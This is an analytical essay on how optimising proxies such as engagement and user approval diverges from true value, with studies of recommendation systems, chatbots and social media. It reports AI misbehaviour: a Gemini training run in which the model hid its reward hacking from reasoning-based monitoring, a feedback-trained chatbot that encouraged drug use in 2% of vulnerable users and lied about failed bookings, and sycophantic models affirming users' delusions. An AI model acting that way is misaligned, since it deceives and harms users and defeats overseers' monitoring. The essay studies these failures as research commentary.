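| Idle time used up | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| Two units taken from c | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Nothing left for c | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

During the first stage, the proxy and the company's true value rise together until true value reaches its maximum at (3, 3, 3). The proxy is still rising at that point, so watching it gives no reason to stop. Taking the first two units from c then lowers true value by 0.20. Most of the damage comes from taking the final unit, which lowers true value by 0.76 and adds only 0.24 to the proxy.

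Over this period, the proxy and true value rise together and then diverge, which looks like Goodhart's law. But the proxy measured features and speed correctly throughout, so measuring them more accurately would not help. An omission can therefore make a metric stop tracking overall value even when the metric has not failed in any of Manheim and Garrabrant's four ways.

Including the missing attribute with a small weight hardly helps either. If the proxy were √a + √b + 0.1√c, the optimiser would leave c with about 0.04 of a unit, and true value would end at 4.44. The two users in a thousand are in roughly this position, because their losses do enter the average return rate, but with too little weight to affect what the company does.

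The company still finishes higher than it started, at 4.24 compared with 3.73. The first theorem does not rule this out, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that its result "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy is bound to end badly. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute must be low enough. Diminishing returns are a common reason the first condition holds.

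The minimum in the example is mild, since neglecting c completely loses only √3, or 1.73. If natural logarithms replace the square roots, value falls without limit as c approaches zero. The company's true value then starts at 1.10, peaks at 3.30, and is at −1.60 and still falling when c reaches 0.01. Whether the theorem describes a minor loss or a disaster depends on how bad the worst case is for the thing left out. That worst case can be very bad for a person with a hijacked bank account or a patient sent home with an infection.

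Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The designers optimise the first two, which are easier to measure. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes they choose.

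*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises a similar, later result by Wang and Huang, who prove that an agent optimising a limited set of evaluation signals must under-invest in the kinds of quality those signals omit.

How much of this applies to real organisations depends mainly on two of the assumptions. The first is that resources freed from the omitted attribute are useful elsewhere. This is true of staff time and screen space, but some harms take no resources to avoid, so an optimiser gains nothing by causing them. The second is that optimisation runs to the end. Companies stop earlier for many reasons, including lawsuits, embarrassment and inefficiency, and a company that stops near (3, 3, 3) has got a good result from an incomplete metric.

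### Two remedies, and what they require

The first remedy in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is to forbid the optimiser from changing anything the proxy omits. If c has to stay at 3, the best the optimiser can do is (3, 3, 3), and every gain in the proxy is a real gain. The optimiser reaches the best possible state here only because c started at the right level. If c had started at 1, the company would have stopped at (4, 4, 1), with a value of 5.00. In practice, designers would have to protect a large set of attributes they have not listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard to do reliably.

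The second is to keep revising the proxy, with people looking at the state of the world at regular intervals and either giving the optimiser a new proxy or switching it off. Without further assumptions this achieves nothing. The optimiser might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first review, so the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when it must do so to increase something in the proxy.

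They then show that people can guarantee improvement for a while if they build the proxy from the attributes where one more unit of resources would currently add the most value. At (1, 1, 3), another unit spent on a or b adds more than another unit spent on c, so the proxy should consist of a and b. At (3, 3, 3), another unit adds the same value wherever it is spent, and the guarantee ends. People must also review the proxy often relative to the speed of the optimiser, so a quarterly review gives little protection against software that changes what millions of people see every hour.

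Combining the remedies works even better. At each review, people put the most and least valuable attributes into the proxy and hold everything else fixed. From (4, 4, 1), they would first let the optimiser trade a against c, which gives (2.5, 4, 2.5), then trade b against one of the other two, and so on towards (3, 3, 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges on the best possible state.

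All of this assumes reviewers can see c and know what it is worth. Meta's anti-scam staff could do that for scam advertising, but a company can't do it for the hijacked accounts if it has never heard about them.

### A training accident at Google

In a recent training run at Google, a measure stopped tracking what it once tracked. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read it for signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well by a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

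Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run, there were 126 at the end. Of these, 89 were mentioned at the start and 80 at the end, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A developer who judged the run by counting words about hacking would have seen a 61% improvement, even though the number of shortcuts had increased.

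The mechanism seems mostly causal. Taking a shortcut leads a model to write about it, so the writing is good evidence of the shortcut, but penalising the writing does not stop the model from taking the shortcut. The model need not have meant to hide anything, because training favours whatever escapes the penalty. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* draws the same lesson from earlier work on reward hacking, that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimisation pressure and comes from the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends.

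Google also looked at a comparable run in which the process that set the rewards no longer had access to the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant there, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. It is weaker evidence about what caused the 26% rise, since a model may learn more shortcuts during training even without the penalty. Dragan and Popa present the episode as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. The policy keeps talk of hacking useful as a measure because models are not trained to reduce it.

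### When optimising a proxy is safe

Goodhart's law is an adage that is too strong if taken literally, since hospitals that set out to reduce infection rates often do reduce infections. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a typical pattern in AI training, in which high proxy reward goes with real quality early on. That link weakens when strong optimisation pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build the proxy.

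How far one can safely optimise a proxy depends on its errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how often very large errors occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that are related to the goal.

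Write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value of an item and ξ is the error. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and are unrelated, then items selected for a very high score m have an average true value of about

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If true values have three times the variance of the errors, a very high score overstates an item's value by a third, but higher scores still mean better items on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. Among the very top scorers, the correlation between score and value shrinks towards zero, so the measure really has ceased to be a good one, just as Strathern's sentence predicts. Selecting by it still pays.

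If very large errors are much more common than very large true values, the highest scores consist almost entirely of error. When the errors are unrelated to the goal, optimising harder only wastes effort. But the errors may be largest where true value is lowest, as when a person's compulsive use of a product makes them look like its happiest customer. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of this kind in which, for one choice of parameters, selecting the top 1 in 900 items by score yields an average true value about 900 times lower than picking items at random.

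Their results describe averages, so a few people could be severely harmed even in the benign case. Applying the results also requires knowing how the errors are distributed, which organisations rarely know because they would have to observe the true goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice.

A nearly perfect proxy can still fail badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a setting with a valuable end and a state that is useful only as a step towards it. Reaching the end earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn the reward again. The proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate step a reward of M/20. If a full cycle takes 100 periods, pursuing the end earns about M/100 per period, while staying at the intermediate step earns five times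 as much. The optimal policy under the proxy is therefore to stay there forever. A dating service that gave itself a little credit for every message could similarly come to favour continued messaging over successful matches, because people who find a partner stop sending messages.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI system pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes will almost always produce a catastrophe. To prevent this by specifying what they want more fully, the designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because doing great damage takes competence. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results, much as the invented company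 did best by stopping at (3, 3, 3). The proof assumes an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and an objective that nobody revises, so it is a warning about where the trend leads and has little bearing on a product team with a quarterly target.

We can know that a best stopping point exists without knowing where it is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how much improvement a proxy can support given the number of human comparisons behind it, whatever method turns those comparisons into a reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains AI systems against a set of plausible proxies that all correlate well enough with the true goal, so that a system no longer gains by exploiting the quirks of a single one.

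Optimising for several proxies at once should help when measures fail, since different proxies tend to fail in different places. It helps much less with omissions, unless at least one of the proxies includes the missing harm. In the worked example, an optimiser that had to score well on both √a + √b and 2√a + √b would still reduce c to zero.

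## Do chatbots trained and chosen by user approval harm a minority of users?

Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer, and developers can use the clicks as a proxy for how good the chatbot is. Developers have mostly trained chatbots on the judgements of paid raters, but users' clicks are free, keep arriving, and come from the people the product is supposed to please. However, a click records only whether the user liked the answer. A user who wants to stop taking their medication may give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages them, just as another user might to an answer that fixed their spreadsheet.

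### A chatbot that harmed 2% of its users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first paper to show in a controlled experiment that training on user feedback can produce a chatbot that harms a few users and treats everyone else well. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. A language model played the users and chose which feedback button each would press. After each round of conversations, training made approved behaviour more likely and disapproved behaviour less likely, and the next round started with the updated model.

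There were four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the tool for buying a ticket failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave later answers better ratings.
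- In political conversations, users approved of agreement, however extreme their views.

When every simulated user gave feedback of this kind, the model learned the harmful behaviour in all four settings, usually within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agreed with extreme opinions.

Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixed population, since it isn't realistic that every user would reward encouragement to take drugs. Background descriptions hinted that some users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and give the other 98% appropriate advice. This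 also happened when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible, and the effect showed little sign of weakening when the group was even smaller.

Such a small group is not safe. Suppose, for example, that 98% of users approve of 80% of sound answers and 10% of harmful ones, while the other 2% approve of 30% of sound answers and 90% of harmful ones.

| What the chatbot gives | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
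|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice to everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement to everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Sound advice to the 98%, harmful encouragement to the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

A chatbot that couldn't tell the two groups apart would score best by giving everyone sound advice, so the majority's good judgement would protect the minority. Once it can tell them apart, that protection is gone, because it can give the 2% what they reward without losing any approval from the 98%. The gain is only 1.2 points, but no loss offsets it. Training on the average therefore produces the harm, whereas dilution in an A/B test hides a harm that a change happens to cause.

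Williams and colleagues then checked whether public benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy would catch the problem. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained on users who all rewarded harmful behaviour. The therapy model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model. General benchmark questions are unlikely to include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

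They also tried two remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The second was to have another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. That often helped, although none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the model trained on filtered conversations stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that the filter let through.

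Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped much either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and they rewarded harm because of their instructions. The experiments therefore show what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Companies also combine clicks with many other training signals. Williams and colleagues accept that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic, but argue that the result matters if even a small fraction of real users reward harmful answers. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no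 information about the rater and so can't tailor its answers.

### Do real people reward answers that are bad for them?

Researchers could not ethically run the therapy experiment on real patients, but they have tested its main assumption in milder situations. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

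They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In a separate experiment, telling people that an answer came from an AI made them trust it less, but it swayed them just as much.

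In one of the experiments, sycophantic answers did more to convince people with a positive attitude towards AI that they were right. But the effects persisted when Cheng and colleagues controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. Mild harm to judgement therefore seems to be common among ordinary users, in addition to the severe harm to a few people.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the comparison chatbot told people they were wrong, and some of the difference may come from that criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that took no side. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that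 part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot, although they asked different questions, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

Ibrahim and colleagues did find a difference over a longer period. In their study of 1,364 people, those assigned to a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. Users of the sycophantic version were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

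A difference as small as 0.19 points could mean that everyone became slightly less satisfied, or that one person in ten dropped by almost two points while the rest stayed the same. An average can't distinguish between these because no experiment can determine the fraction of people harmed.

The same researchers let 500 other people try three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The sycophantic one was the chatbot that 54.6% of people most wanted to keep talking to, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

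The best evidence from everyday use comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations without showing researchers the raw text. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, get them to leave moral judgements to Claude, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution or told them they had a grand spiritual identity.

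They also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but far below average when they had sent someone a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it. So ratings can reveal a harm that the user has noticed, but a person who now believes in a conspiracy against them may be grateful for the help and give it a thumbs up.

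The classifiers make mistakes, people who rate answers are not typical users, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Thumbs ratings also don't automatically determine what a company trains for. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons between answers, on 360 prompts written to invite harmful answers. Picking the answers it scored highest made harmful answers neither much more nor much less common, so this method favoured them less than raw thumbs ratings would have but did not correct the problem.

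### How much of this comes from training on approval?

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on training models to produce the answers that people prefer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this by measuring three open models at each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of good answers, and then from comparisons between better and worse answers. On three sycophancy tests, the models had at least 92% of their later score before the comparison stage. That stage raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% in a later stage that rewards answers a computer can check, without human approval.

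*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one group had earlier found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but a later check of OpenAI's models did not. It also notes that the data used for the comparison stage rewards flattering a user's self-image.

Training a chatbot to be friendly can also make it less accurate, whatever users think of its tone. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and by about 11 points when users stated a belief in their question.

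So approval is not the only source of sycophancy, and it may not be the main one. But Yang and colleagues studied small models trained on fixed sets of comparisons. They did not test models that learn from the clicks of the people they flatter, which Williams and colleagues simulated. Approval can also do damage after training, when a company compares finished versions and releases the one that users like best.

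### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This happened at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The two detailed accounts are the company's own explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

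In early 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team updating it had come to use the share of people who came back each day or week as an important measure. That March, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

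OpenAI trains each update on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs up and down, and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. According to the Times, the staff who investigated said that training had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

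OpenAI's engineers produced many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Staff called the winner HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before release, also gave good results. But none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the company's guidelines for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

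The remaining check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Some of them said HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

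OpenAI's managers had to weigh good metrics against the judgement of a few colleagues, and they went with the metrics. The company says it launched the model because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and that this was the wrong call.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI also described more serious effects, including answers that fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

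The A/B test correctly measured which version users liked and came back to, and that version was HH. The users who complained loudly may have been a minority, or people may enjoy flattery in one answer but tire of it after a weekend.

The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI said its responses were more balanced, and they probably were compared with HH's. But Altman had already written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI did not release GPT-5, a new default model that flattered users less, until August.

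HH irritated many people at once, in a way they could recognise and post online, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. A milder version of the same fault stayed in use. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life that April, have sued OpenAI.

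Reporters tracked down these cases, and people also have such crises without any chatbot, so we can't tell from them how many crises GG or HH caused. OpenAI could not know either, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Either way, a team that measures success by frequent use counts the users who tend to be doing worst as its biggest successes.

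### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI published its first estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the percentages convert to numbers of users as follows.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
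| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people fall into more than one row, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to nearly 3 million.

These are estimates of people in distress, not of people whom ChatGPT harmed. With 800 million users, a large number would be suicidal or psychotic in any week even if chatbots had no effect on them. Some of them may have opened ChatGPT to ask for help and received it. The third row is closer to measuring an effect of the product, but an attached user might otherwise have had nobody to talk to. Estimating the harm would require knowing how the same people would have fared with a different chatbot, or with none.

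The figures are also rough. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures something this rare can change the result considerably, and some people will be flagged wrongly. Mental health professionals told the Times that the company may be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. That estimate covers people who might be vulnerable, so it doesn't contradict a much lower count of people who show signs in one week.

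Groups this small barely affect usage figures, and they are nearly as hard to find in academic studies. At a rate of 0.07%, the 1,364 participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues would include about one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could detect such harm much more easily. By the same power calculation as for the invented service, it would need roughly 34,000 users in each arm of an A/B test to detect a version of the chatbot that doubled the rate from 0.07% to 0.14%, if it could flag people reliably. Such a test could show that one version leads to more crises than another, which none of the evidence so far has established for any commercial chatbot.

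OpenAI also reported that an October update to GPT-5 had made its answers safer. Compared with the August version, the update gave 65% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and about 80% fewer in those about emotional reliance. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in such answers on self-harm and suicide. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers.

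The company did not say how common the bad answers had been in ordinary use, so a 65% cut could be a large or small improvement. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. All of these figures describe answers, so they don't show whether users were any better off afterwards.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit organisation Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but found that it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

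### Choosing chatbots by who comes back

Some users found GPT-5, the safer model, cold and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company later let customers choose a friendlier or quirkier personality.

The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who could see it, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

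OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether people return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. People often do return to a product for that reason, and a company can win 5% more users by making a better product. The memo alone doesn't show that OpenAI made ChatGPT less safe to reach the goal.

The 0.15% of users with heightened attachment are far too few to account for a 5% rise, so the goal did not depend on keeping vulnerable people hooked. The danger to them is more indirect, because if a warmer and more flattering tone brings back enough ordinary users, a company has a reason to adopt it for everyone, including the people it could hurt.

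Other companies also judge chatbots by whether people return. In September 2026, researchers at Meta described a method for predicting how a new version of an AI assistant will affect engagement before any user has tried it (Li, Nath and colleagues, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*). An A/B test takes seven days, and there are not enough slots to test every idea. They therefore trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. To assess a new version, they have it answer 4,832 prepared prompts, score the answers with the classifier, and combine the scores with other information about the version to predict the result of a real A/B test.

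In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the method made 75 confident predictions. The experiments confirmed 58 of them and found no significant change in the other 17, and none of the predictions pointed in the wrong direction. Meta uses the method to decide which model versions and sets of standing instructions to A/B test.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that "engagement is not user welfare" and that a return within six hours does not show whether the assistant was useful. Someone who comes back because the first answer failed counts as a success, as with Bing's faulty search results. The researchers therefore say that launch decisions should depend on randomised experiments and human review, never on the score.

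They also make no claims about subgroups, because they did not break down their data by language, location or type of user. A version that helped an underrepresented group but barely changed overall engagement could be dropped "without appearing in any metric we report". A version that harmed a group of the same size could just as easily advance to the A/B test, which would again measure average engagement.

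## What harms did social media companies' own measures fail to show?

Social media companies chose posts by predicted engagement years before Meta tried to predict which chatbot would bring people back. When someone opens an app such as Instagram, software collects posts it could show them, estimates how likely they are to react to each one, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, such as replying, retweeting or staying on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

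The software has to combine its predictions into one score. In an invented example, a feed counts one reply as ten likes. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of getting a like from a certain user and a 1% chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.20 + 10 × 0.01, or 0.30. A post insulting the party that the user votes for has a 3% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.53 and appears first, even though the user may be replying only to object.

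### What people react to and what they want

Ranking by engagement uses people's reactions to infer what they want to see. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that these reactions are a biased guide. Fast, emotional responses are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. Software that predicts behaviour therefore learns mostly about people's impulses.

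The software's earlier choices also affect the data it learns from, since people can react only to posts they see. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which people evaluated songs by unknown artists from a list ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but different songs became popular under identical conditions, and a song's quality poorly predicted its success.

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. They used each person's browser to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. By a common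 rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants rated | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How the reader felt about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
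| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal A/B tests found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site. By that measure it was an improvement, but overall, users only slightly preferred the tweets it selected to the newest ones, and they liked the political tweets it selected less than the newest political tweets.

Asking people what they want has its own problem. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by what participants said they wanted to see, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and less abuse of the participant's own side. Abuse of the other side remained about as common.

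The audit compared two sets of tweets for the same people at one moment. It did not assign anyone to use either feed over time, so it can't show how months of angry tweets affect a person. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets one by one is unlike scrolling past them.

### A user who can't stop

A company could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users' happiness. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, in which case the user continues. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue.

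The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected number of items in a session is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected net benefit to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items they went on to consume after they had had enough, which cost them time and gave them nothing. Here are some invented cases with v = 1.5 and W = 1:

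| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 2.0 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.90 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |

An A/B test that recorded only session length could not distinguish the second row from the last row. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only p, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit. If the company raises p any further, the reflective self stops opening the app, so the company would see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly collapse.

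In this model, content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable, in which case some increase in p raises engagement and also makes the user better off. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl. Refilling the salad is fine, but guests who keep eating the crisps may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

The model optimistically assumes that a user's reflective self correctly predicts what a typical visit will be worth, so nobody in it does worse on average than they would by staying away. A 13-year-old or a depressed adult may predict this less accurately. People also differ in how hard they find it to stop, so the same feed could be enjoyable for most users but leave some worse off.

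### Counting views and counting people

Companies also measure harmful content directly, but the result depends heavily on what they count. Meta's usual measure is prevalence, the estimated share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. In 2021 a senior executive announced that the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook was 0.05%, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, in which the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) summarizes internal Meta research.

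A rate of 0.05% means that five in every 10,000 views are of violating posts. But suppose that every user sees 300 posts a day, or 2,100 a week, and that each post has the same 0.05% chance of being a violating one. The chance of seeing none in a week is then 0.9995 to the power of 2,100, or about 35%, so about 65% of users would see at least one.

The posts might instead be concentrated among a few people. The average user still sees 1.05 of them a week, and prevalence is still 0.05%:

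| Who sees the violating posts | Users who see at least one in a week | Average number that each of them sees |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at random | 65% | 1.6 |
| Only a tenth of users | 10% | 10.5 |
| Only a hundredth of users | 1% | 105 |

A moderation team can use prevalence to check whether it is removing bad posts faster, but not to tell which row of the table describes the company's users. Software that gives people more of what they react to tends to concentrate bad posts among those who react to them, as it did with scam advertising.

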